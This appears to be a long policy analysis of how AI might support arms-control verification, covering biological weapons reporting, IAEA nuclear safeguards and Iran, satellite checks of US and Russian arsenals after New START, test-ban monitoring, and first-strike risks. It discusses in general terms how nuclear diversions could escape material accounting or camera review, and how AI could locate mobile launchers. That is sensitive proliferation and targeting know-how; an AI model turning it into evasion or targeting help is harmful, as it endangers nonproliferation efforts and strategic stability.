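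The record since 2001 mostly supports Lewis. Satellite images, genome sequencing and AI have improved greatly, yet member states are still debating whether to open talks on binding measures. In 2024, Revill saw a similar gap between what was technically possible and what member states thought. But nobody has tried AI on the convention's own problems, so AI's failure to change the politics is weak evidence about what it could do. The political explanation also doesn't fit many of the missing annual reports, because the countries involved seem willing to report but unable to.

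Fluegel doubts that AI will solve verification, but he thinks the convention's supporters should use the president's interest while it lasts, for example by asking the United States to provide poorer members with AI tools for research and reporting. Members have already promised this kind of cooperation under the convention, and many developing countries care more about it than about inspections. Fluegel warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was slipping away, and little has happened in the year since to suggest otherwise.

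### A pilot and an agreement

Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial that would use only the annual reports and public information. Governments would receive any concerns, and the reasoning behind them, in writing and have time to reply. The organisers would measure whether reports became more complete, how many questions the system raised, how many of those the replies resolved, and whether countries thought the system had treated them fairly.

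These measures would show whether the system was useful and tolerable, but not whether it could find a violation, because the countries that volunteer are probably the ones with least to hide. The organisers could test its ability to find violations by hiding invented programmes in copies of the data and comparing how many teams with and without AI find. Another team could try to make the programmes harder to detect. The technical case would be much stronger if AI found many more of them without raising many false alarms. If the analysts did as well without AI, or if simple deception defeated it, the American proposal would offer little beyond help with forms.

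The political question needs a different trial. A few countries with advanced biotechnology industries, preferably including some that distrust each other, could agree in advance on what happens when two unrelated kinds of evidence point to a facility. Its government would answer questions within a month and then accept a short visit, with agreed limits on what visitors could see. The countries could start with civilian sites and wouldn't need the consent of all 189 members. Lewis would have to reconsider if a government let visitors into a facility it would otherwise have kept closed. If governments signed up but refused the first awkward request, better software probably wouldn't change their minds.

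## Keeping civilian nuclear programmes peaceful and safe

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the IAEA has inspectors with a legal right to enter nuclear sites. These inspectors have started using AI, so we can look at what it adds where inspections work, and then at Iran, where inspections have mostly stopped.

### How inspectors check a nuclear programme

A state with a full safeguards agreement reports all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these reports with each plant's own records, then count or measure the material themselves. They also check that the plant matches the design the state declared, because an undeclared pipe could carry material away unnoticed.

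Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. Cameras film the places where material could move, such as the pond where used reactor fuel cools. If the seals are intact and the footage contains nothing unexpected, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

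Seals and accounts cover only the material a state has declared. To look for secret work, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send the dust to a laboratory. Uranium particles are very hard to clean up completely, and finding even a few enriched to 60% would contradict a plant's claim that it makes only fuel enriched to 5%. Analysts also study satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and news. An extra agreement, called an additional protocol, gives inspectors access to more places and information.

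The IAEA uses all this to reach a conclusion about each state every year. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material.

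### Sorting camera footage

In 2021 the IAEA had more than 1,300 cameras running day and night at nuclear sites. The usual software flags any movement, so inspectors have to look through many images of people doing ordinary work.

IAEA researchers have trained neural networks to detect particular objects. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes software that recognises casks, the heavy containers that carry used fuel from ponds to dry storage. In tests at power stations with Canadian-designed CANDU reactors, it was far more accurate than motion detection. It can also fill in part of the inspector's report.

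*Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* describes earlier work by the agency, in which software scored a mean average precision of 92.9% at finding casks in 475 images. The score falls when the software misses a cask or marks one that isn't there. It doesn't measure how often the software would catch attempts to steal fuel.

The largest published reduction in inspectors' review work comes from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, which works alongside the IAEA. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that a new tool cut the number of events inspectors had to review over six months by 98%, from 700 to 11. Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU.

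Nuclear sites differ so much that a single model would not suit them all. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how inspectors train a separate model for each camera and area of interest. They start with a general vision model and add a small classifier that learns to detect whether an image contains the relevant activity. The software selects the images that would be most useful for training, presents them for an inspector to label, and extends those labels to similar images.

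The Joint Research Centre says that the tool still finds everything that matters, but its announcement gives no figure for missed events. That figure matters more than the time saved, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes while a missed event could be the removal of nuclear material. Experts at an IAEA technical meeting made the same point, recommending that developers penalise missed events when they train such systems. A low miss rate is also hard to prove. A tool that misses 1 relevant event in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of finding all the events in a test of 300.

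Somebody diverting fuel would also try to disguise the removal as something the model hadn't learned to flag, perhaps by using a different container. General AI models may help with this, because an inspector can search for an object by describing it in words, without first collecting hundreds of pictures of it. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of search on images from a training exercise for inspectors. The software processed the images overnight and the trainees liked being able to search by text, but their approval doesn't show how accurate the search was.

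### Searching open sources

The IAEA also uses machine learning to decide which news stories, papers and other public documents its analysts should read. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes software that rates each item's relevance and sorts it by subject. There appear to be no public figures on how many important items the software misses or how much time it saves.

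Confidentiality makes newer models harder to use. Analysts have to combine public information with states' secret declarations, some of it on a network with no internet connection, so they can't simply send the files to a commercial chatbot. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA lists faster processing of documents in many languages on that network among the capabilities it wants outside help to develop.

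The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, concluded that AI already made reviewing footage and open sources more efficient but could not replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Some of its technical judgements, such as the claim that AI does not reason, are now dated. The case for leaving conclusions to people is stronger, because a government is unlikely to accept an accusation from software, as is also true for biological weapons.

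### The limit set by measurement

Most reactor fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Counting may not reveal that somebody has removed a few of the thin fuel rods, called pins, from inside an assembly. *Reconstructing patterns of missing fuel pins in PWR spent nuclear fuel assemblies* (Al-dbissi, Pázsit and Vinai, 2026) investigates whether neural networks can identify the missing pins from neutron measurements. Better checks for partly emptied assemblies are among the IAEA's 17 top priorities for outside support.

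Inspectors can't count liquids, powders or gases. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, so they have to measure what goes in and what comes out, then calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material measured at a plant almost never matches its records exactly, even when none has been diverted, because every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed for, an uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms. That is ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon.

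If 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years, they should raise the alarm when more than about 132 kilograms is unaccounted for. A state that diverted 8 kilograms would then set off the alarm in about 6% of years, compared with 5% if it diverted nothing. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 weapons.

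Inspectors can improve on this without AI by closing the accounts more often. The error for one month would be less than 7 kilograms. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, leaving an error of about 23 kilograms for the year. But if a badly calibrated instrument read 1% too high every month, the errors would add up to the full 80 kilograms.

AI could help by combining many signals from the plant, such as tank levels, temperatures, pressures and radiation. Let r be the random error in one estimate of the plutonium, and b the error that all the estimates share. Combining n estimates gives

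total error = √(b² + r²/n)

The 1% uncertainty in the table combines a random error of 0.8% and a shared error of 0.6%. These two component figures are invented.

| Estimates combined | Random error left | Shared error | Total error | Error on 8,000 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 80 kg |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.72% | 58 kg |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.63% | 51 kg |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 48 kg |

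Even with unlimited data, the error is still six times the amount needed for one weapon. AI can't remove an error that the measurements share unless it has a more accurate measurement to compare them with. It also can't reliably account for plutonium stuck in a pipe that no instrument covers. More accurate instruments and better sampling would reduce these errors, with or without AI.

AI may be more useful for detecting the actions needed to divert plutonium, which might include opening a valve at an unusual time or draining a tank faster than normal. Software could flag these even if the missing amount was too small to measure.

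In *The Power of Priors*, Shoman and Honnold (2022) tested a version of this idea on a simulated enrichment plant. They trained a neural network to recognise losses of uranium, then measured how well it detected three patterns of loss. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means the network found every loss without a false alarm and 0 means it found none.

| Losses used in training | Score on pattern 1 | Score on pattern 2 | Score on pattern 3 |
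|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 only | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 2 only | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 3 only | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Small, equal losses everywhere in the plant | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

The network was excellent at detecting the kind of loss it had been trained on and nearly useless on the others. Training it on unrealistic losses spread throughout the plant made it much better at detecting unfamiliar patterns, but it was still far from reliable. Software trained only on normal operation doesn't need examples of theft. But Shoman and Honnold report that measurement error limited earlier systems of this kind, which would probably do worse than ordinary accounting in most cases. Newer models might do better, but developers would still have few real diversions to test them on.

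### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a hard test of whether remote analysis can replace inspectors' access. Since the war began in June 2025, inspectors have not been able to check the country's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%.

Inspectors have had some access to other sites. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November, on the day the agency's board demanded fuller reports on the country's uranium. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged site except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not entered any of the bombed sites. New American and Israeli attacks then stopped all inspections on 28 February.

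In June the two sides in the war signed a memorandum on ending it, and *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Reuters, 2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. They did not resume at the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country and that Iran's Leader had not authorised talks, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

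The IAEA still had commercial satellite images throughout this period. The next table draws on the agency's February report and a later one, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Place | What analysts saw | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites | Activity at both, and later damage to entrance buildings at Natanz | The purpose of the activity, or whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium |
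| Isfahan tunnels | Regular traffic at the entrance | Whether the vehicles were moving the enriched uranium stored inside |
| Khondab heavy water plant | Severe damage, two days after the reported attack | Whether Iran had stopped all its heavy water work |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | No confirmed location | Where it was, or whether it held nuclear material |

AI could help analysts by counting the vehicles at the tunnels every day, or by searching thousands of images for a new road or ventilation shaft. It would help much less with the last column, because a picture of a tunnel entrance doesn't show how enriched the uranium inside is. Uranium is also much harder to track from space than a missile silo because it is so compact. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium would take up only about 130 litres, although Iran would have to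 divide it among many containers for safety.

After seeing the traffic at Isfahan in satellite images, the IAEA asked on 6 February to check the uranium in the tunnels. Iran replied the same day that normal inspections were untenable. Faster analysis of the images might have led to the request sooner, but there is no reason to think it would have changed Iran's reply.

Governments have spies and better satellites, so they may know more than the IAEA. Reuters reported in February that the agency and Western powers believed most of the highly enriched uranium had survived the attacks. But the IAEA said in its June report that it could not provide information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

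Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium in the IAEA's figure, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's reports and the plants' past output. This method works for a short gap in inspections at a plant that is running normally, but it works badly after a year and a half that includes two bombing campaigns. If inspectors return and find less uranium than they expect, the missing material might have been destroyed, buried or secretly moved.

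This is what we would expect if institutions limit what AI can do. In a joint statement, the United States, Britain, France and Germany cited the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged sites. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* quotes the view that only inspections can establish the facts needed for any agreement. But one country in the middle of a conflict can't represent every case. If a country refuses access to one building but allows visits elsewhere, AI might find inconsistencies that inspectors could follow up.

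### More reactors for a small inspectorate

The IAEA has about 870 safeguards staff, including about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the IAEA's regular budget at €442.1 million for all its work, from safeguards to cancer treatment.

Nuclear power could grow much faster than this budget. AllMind AI, a news aggregator, reports that 416 reactors now operate with a total capacity of about 376 gigawatts, and that the IAEA projects 561 to 992 gigawatts by 2050, an increase of 49% to 164%. If inspections rose in proportion, the roughly 3,000 that the agency carried out in 2024 would become about 4,500 to 7,900.

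The real increase could be smaller, because the IAEA inspects relatively little in countries that already have nuclear weapons, and China is building many of the new reactors. It could be larger if countries choose small reactors, because twenty small reactors on separate sites need more visits than one large power station with the same total capacity. Some may be on ships or move between sites, which makes them harder to monitor.

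AI could absorb part of the extra work. To use invented percentages, if inspectors spent 20% of their time reviewing footage and AI saved 90% of that, it would free 18% of their time, equivalent to about 50 of the 275 inspectors. The same staff could then handle about 22% more work, less than half the increase needed under the lowest growth projection if inspections rose in proportion to that growth. AI could also save time on translation and report writing, but inspectors would still have to travel to each site.

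The IAEA has made AI one of its six strategic initiatives, under the name SGAi. The agency pays for inspections from its regular budget but increasingly depends on voluntary contributions from governments and other partners to develop new tools. World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* describes how planning for safeguards while designing a plant can also save work. For example, a designer could leave a clear view for cameras, which would make the footage easier to review with or without AI.

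### Reactor safety and licensing

A reactor's operator and the national regulator are mainly responsible for keeping it safe. A large pressurised-water reactor can have around 1,200 alarms, and a single fault may set off many of them. AI could help operators find the original fault, or notice a slow change before any alarm sounds. In a test on data from a CANDU reactor, a neural network often identified likely fuel defects earlier than existing methods did.

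This is useful evidence for common faults that develop gradually, but serious accidents are too rare to provide much training data. Developers therefore have to rely on simulations, which may leave out the combination of failures that causes the next accident. For now, it makes sense to use AI to advise operators while keeping the separate systems that shut the reactor down automatically.

AI can also help with the paperwork that regulators require. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA* describes Neutron, a search tool trained on millions of pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A reviewer could use such a tool to find how the commission dealt with a similar pump or valve decades ago.

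Critics of faster licensing worry that reviewers will check less. An AI summary might not mention that a safety test is missing, and a reviewer with a deadline might not look for it. If the company used a similar model to write its application, both models might overlook the same problem. Reviewers in the United States are under pressure to decide quickly, because President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025 to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

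No published trial appears to have tested whether AI makes licensing reviews better or worse. Regulators could run one by giving old applications with known errors to reviewers with and without AI, then comparing how many errors each group found and how long they took. If AI finds the relevant documents in an hour instead of a week, the regulator can spend the saved time on harder questions or issue the licence sooner. Scrutiny would suffer only if the regulator issued the licence sooner and the longer search had been giving reviewers time to notice problems.

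### What would show that AI had changed the conclusions

The best evidence so far is that AI saves inspectors time. To test whether it also improves their conclusions, the IAEA could stage removals of dummy fuel, some in unfamiliar containers, and mix the footage with ordinary recordings. The test would show an improvement if inspectors using AI caught more of the staged removals than those reviewing the footage in the usual way.

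Inspectors who rely on a reprocessing plant's yearly accounts have little chance of noticing a gradual loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium. To test whether detection software could do better, researchers could add simulated losses to a plant's real operating data without telling the people running the software. If it reliably found these losses, including patterns absent from its training, and raised no more false alarms than the present system, the IAEA could claim to be able to detect such losses at large plants, which it can't claim from the yearly accounts today.

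AI's ability to find secret facilities is harder to test, because real ones are rare and most suspicious signs will have innocent explanations, as with biological weapons. For each lead that AI found first, the agency could record whether the state allowed a visit and what inspectors found. It could also track how many of the 61 states in the middle group join the 75 for which it can vouch for all nuclear material. An increase would be good evidence that AI had helped only if those states had not also started to provide more information or access.

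## Checking nuclear arsenals without inspectors on site

IAEA safeguards cover civilian nuclear material, not the arsenals of nuclear-armed states. The United States and Russia own nearly 90% of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons. They inspected each other's long-range forces under New START, a treaty they signed in 2010, until the inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Satellites and AI might be able to do some of the inspectors' work.

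### What New START limited

Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers. It could own no more than 800 launchers, including empty ones, so that neither side could keep hundreds of spares and fill them quickly. A launcher could be a silo, a submarine's launch tube, a bomber, or a truck that carries and fires a missile.

Twice a year the two countries exchanged data on their forces, and they notified each other when a weapon moved to another base or a launcher received a missile. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

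Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts showed them its front end with a cover over the warheads. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared their count with the number the hosts had declared. If the hosts said an object under the cover was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Bombers were simpler, because the treaty counted each one as a single warhead whatever it carried.

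Inspections never restarted after the pandemic, according to *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation because of American support for Ukraine, and both countries then stopped exchanging data.

American intelligence agencies could still roughly track Russia's forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale breach after the suspension but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. This suggests that, without the other side's help, satellites and spying can rule out a large build-up but can't determine whether there has been a small one.

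A large build-up is now legal. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, though it considers this highly unlikely. The United States could arm its bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to its submarines would take many months because each submarine would have to return to port.

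### How satellites would replace the visits

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes an agreement without on-site inspections, because Russia opposes them on its territory. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits and start exchanging data again. Each would also arrange its weapons so that the other's satellites can count them, an approach called "cooperative technical means". This goes further than earlier treaties, which mostly required countries not to hide their weapons from satellites.

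The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, is a partial precedent. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed its provisions until 1986, checking on each other with satellites and other intelligence.

| Weapon | What satellites can already show | What the owner would do to help |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | New construction, and the cranes and trucks that load a missile | Open the lid at a time the other side chooses |
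| Submarines | Submarines in port | Open the hatches over the launch tubes |
| Bombers | Aircraft parked at known bases | Paint a code on the wings or body |
| Missile trucks | Trucks in the open, which analysts identify by their size and axles | Paint a code on them and bring them out of their shelters |
| Warheads on a missile | Nothing while the nose cone is on | Take off the nose cone as a satellite passes |

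New silos are very hard to hide. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and in 2021 analysts outside government found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Loading a missile is also hard to hide. According to an American study from 2000, loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass more often than that should catch some of the work. Radar satellites can take pictures at night and through cloud.

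The two countries could avoid exposing warheads by agreeing to count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of them, as New START did for bombers. The method is simple, but a country's count would not fall if it put fewer warheads on its missiles.

Morić and Korda think governments would accept satellite monitoring more easily than on-site inspections. A satellite hundreds of kilometres away can't reveal what a warhead is made of, and no foreign officers would walk around the base.

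### The work for AI and the work for people

AI would do the routine monitoring because the two countries have too many sites for people to study every image. In the proposal, software finds, classifies and counts the bombers in radar images of an air base. When the sky clears, the system directs a sharper camera at the same aircraft to read their codes.

Software would also monitor the places where countries store warheads. It can compare two radar images of the same ground to detect tyre tracks that an ordinary photograph would not show, and then alert an analyst. The country being monitored could make traffic easier to detect by covering the road with packed sand or by laying metal chains that a truck would push out of place.

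People would choose which silos to open, compare the codes with the other country's declaration and decide whether to ask that country about an alert. They would take disputes to a joint commission, as they did under New START.

Developers would need to train the software separately for each country's weapons. American silo lids slide sideways, while Russian ones swing upwards, so a model trained only on American silos might not recognise an open Russian one. Missile trucks differ in length and number of axles. The only visible difference between nuclear-armed B-52 bombers and the non-nuclear version is a fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of the body, which would be a single pixel in a good commercial image. Snow, shadows and camouflage add more variation. SIPRI (2024) lists unreliable output and a lack of good data among the things that could slow the use of AI in nuclear forces,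 including for surveillance.

An agreement could reduce this problem by having each country supply labelled pictures of its own weapons. Newer general models should also need fewer examples. China would probably remain the hardest case because it is the most secretive of the three about its forces.

### What satellites can't count

A satellite image can't show whether an object on top of a missile is a warhead or a dummy. This is only a limited problem, because treaties cap the number of warheads. If analysts count three objects on a missile, it carries at most three warheads, and a government has little reason to pass off dummies as real ones.

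A bigger problem is that nobody knows whether commercial satellites can reliably distinguish a loaded silo from an empty one. Morić and Korda show a commercial image of a submarine with open hatches, in which five bumps could be either missile canisters or watertight seals. American spy satellites produce images about three times as sharp, as outsiders learned in 2019 when Donald Trump tweeted a classified picture of an Iranian launch site. But governments rarely want to publish such pictures, so commercial ones would be more useful for proving a violation in public.

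Stored warheads are the largest gap in monitoring. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States has about 200. New START did not limit these weapons or allow inspections of storage sites. Satellites might show that a truck had left a storage site, but not what it was carrying, and they would probably miss the removal of a few warheads. Morić and Korda would eventually like inspectors to return, starting with sites that a country says are empty, because these have fewer secrets to protect.

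The comparison with New START should also account for the limits of its inspections. After inspectors named a base, the host country had an hour before it had to lock the base down, and Russia often used that hour to drive missile trucks away. Inspectors could count the warheads on only one missile per visit.

Satellites might make up for poorer checks by making more of them. Suppose that a share x of a country's missiles carry more warheads than it has declared, and that each check of an overloaded missile has a chance q of revealing the extra warheads. If the other side chooses n missiles at random, its chance of catching at least one violation is about

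1 − (1 − xq)^n

The table compares ten on-site visits that miss no violations with 50 satellite checks that miss half the violations they should find. The figures are invented except the number of visits, which was New START's yearly limit for this type of inspection.

| Checks in a year | 10% of missiles overloaded | 1% of missiles overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 visits that never miss | 65% | 10% |
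| 50 satellite checks that miss half | 92% | 22% |

With these numbers, the satellites do better, but only because their errors are random. If the owner found a cover that hid the extra warheads from every satellite, 50 checks would be no better than one. Morić and Korda accept that their method would at first be less likely to catch violations than a system with inspectors, but they expect the difference to shrink as analysts learn each country's normal routines.

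### The example of nuclear tests

Governments already have a worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions from a distance, and it shows how far improved analysis can go without inspections. The system is the monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and it operates even though the treaty has never entered into force. The United States, China and several other countries that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect have not done so.

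The network's seismic stations record vibrations from earthquakes, mining and explosions. Software must work out which faint signals at different stations came from the same event, and where it happened. NET-VISA, a machine-learning system that Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth described in 2013, uses past recordings to estimate how signals travel and how reliably each station detects them. It missed about 60% fewer events than the network's standard software, and found some that human analysts had missed.

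Detecting an event doesn't always reveal its cause. In February 2026 American officials said that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and had muffled the signal, a technique known as decoupling. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) quotes Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, as replying that its network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, but both events were far smaller. Floyd said nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

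Inspectors might have found evidence at the suspected test site, but they can't use the inspection rules of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until it enters into force. Better software may help the monitoring network identify smaller explosions, but a government could then test something smaller still. Doubt about whether a country has tested matters because Trump had already threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". An agreement that relied on satellites would have the same weakness if it gave neither side a way to take a closer look when an image was ambiguous.

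### Whether finding weapons makes war more likely

Software that can count missile trucks could also help an attacker destroy them. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country believing that enough of the other's weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. If AI made those weapons easy to find, an attacker might think it could destroy them all. The country that feared such an attack might be even more dangerous, because in a crisis it could fire its weapons before losing them, or let lower-ranking officers launch them.

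Submarines matter most because they are the hardest weapons to find. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, that would amount to a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of the United States' twelve planned new missile submarines goes on its first patrol. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, but the navy expects to use those submarines for decades.

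The usual reply is that a successful first strike is extremely difficult. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine within minutes and prevent the other country from launching its missiles as soon as it detected the attack. If an attacker has a chance k of destroying each of n launchers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying them all is k^n.

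| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

An attacker that is 95% effective would almost certainly fail, and a single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. No government could test its real success rate in advance, so even one that believed it had reached 99.9% would have to consider that it might be wrong. But the table also shows how quickly this protection could disappear. The outcomes also might not be independent, since one breakthrough in sensing could reveal all the submarines at once.

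Defenders can also hide their weapons and build decoys. Suppose a country has 100 missile trucks and 300 convincing copies, and the attacker has 200 warheads. With one warhead for each target, the attacker would leave about half of the real trucks untargeted. If AI could recognise 270 of the copies, only 130 targets would remain, and the attacker would have enough warheads for all of them. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post on the pimpale blog, argues that satellites and AI could locate most of the launchers a country has out on its roads. It accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but says an attacker with better AI could adapt faster.

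This danger would exist without any agreement, because governments want to find each other's weapons for their war plans. The satellite proposal would add little to the danger by counting silos, since their positions are already known. An attacker needs to know where a truck is now, but someone checking a treaty can use a week-old picture. Morić and Korda would also let owners hide or remove some kinds of markings when trucks leave their base.

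Two parts of the plan could still help an attacker. Labelled pictures used to train software to count trucks at a base could also train it to find them elsewhere. Morić and Korda also look forward to satellites that watch continuously, which would make it possible to track the trucks as well as count them. An agreement could reduce both risks by limiting shared pictures to weapons at their bases and keeping the checks occasional. China has the most reason to insist on these limits, because it has far fewer weapons to lose than the United States or Russia.

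### Fewer specialists and no negotiations

The United States has cut funding for several offices that would carry out a new agreement. The Federation of American Scientists names the State Department, the nuclear non-proliferation office of the National Nuclear Security Administration, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't give amounts.

AI could do some of the lost work, such as examining routine images or searching the records of old inspections. Replacing people who know how to write the rules and settle arguments about them would be harder. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, told CFR that disagreements are inevitable however detailed the text is. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the same talks, said experienced staff used to train the next generation, but that this succession has now been broken.

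There may be little to negotiate at present. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but did not accept it. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a new and better one. His officials want the new treaty to include China. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

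On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov was slightly more encouraging, saying the three foreign ministries would keep working on the summit's topics (Life.ru, *Ушаков*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes one hopeful sign, that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep cuts by the other two before it will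 negotiate.

Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites would work well for checking the freeze, because a new silo is easy to spot. The promise not to add warheads would be much harder to check unless the countries also agreed to expose their warheads.

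This history mostly supports the view that institutions are the main constraint. Russia offered to keep the arsenal limits without any checks, and the United States still didn't accept, so better monitoring would probably not have preserved them. But Russia's refusal to admit inspectors is an obstacle to a full treaty, and satellites could remove that obstacle if the governments wanted such a treaty.

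### A trial with open silos

The United States could test much of the proposal on its own territory without waiting for Russia. The air force has 400 silos with missiles and 50 without. It could open a random selection as commercial satellites passed overhead, then ask analysts, some using AI and some not, which ones held missiles. If a team judged 59 silos without a mistake, we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 5%. Another team should try to fool the analysts with covers and inflatable missiles.

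The same trial could also test whether the fear of a first strike is justified. During an exercise, the organisers could hide trucks built to look like missile launchers, then ask a third team to find them using the counting software and its training pictures. If the software counted weapons accurately at their bases but barely helped to find the hidden trucks, that objection would be much weaker. The air force might need to keep some of these results secret.

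Russia and the United States could then each open a few silos at times chosen by the other. This would show whether software trained on one country's silos works on another's, and whether the two governments will cooperate when no inspectors are involved. If analysts couldn't tell full silos from empty ones, an agreement would have to count every silo as full or bring inspectors back. If analysts could tell them apart but the governments refused to open the lids, the remaining obstacle would be political.

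## Whether AI can help rival states agree

Satellites and laboratory visits can work well and still go unused because governments won't agree to them. Some of these disagreements come from missing information or well-founded distrust, and AI might reduce both.

### Why rivals miss deals that would help them both

War damages both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments sometimes fail to find it. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 points. Country A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would do 10 points of damage to each side. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 points is better than war for both.

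One reason negotiations fail is that each government has private information about its own strength and determination, and can get a better deal by exaggerating them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it. In the example above, a country that expects to win 90% of the time wants at least 80 points, and a rival that expects to win 50% of the time wants at least 40. The territory is worth only 100 points, so no division satisfies both countries and they fight.

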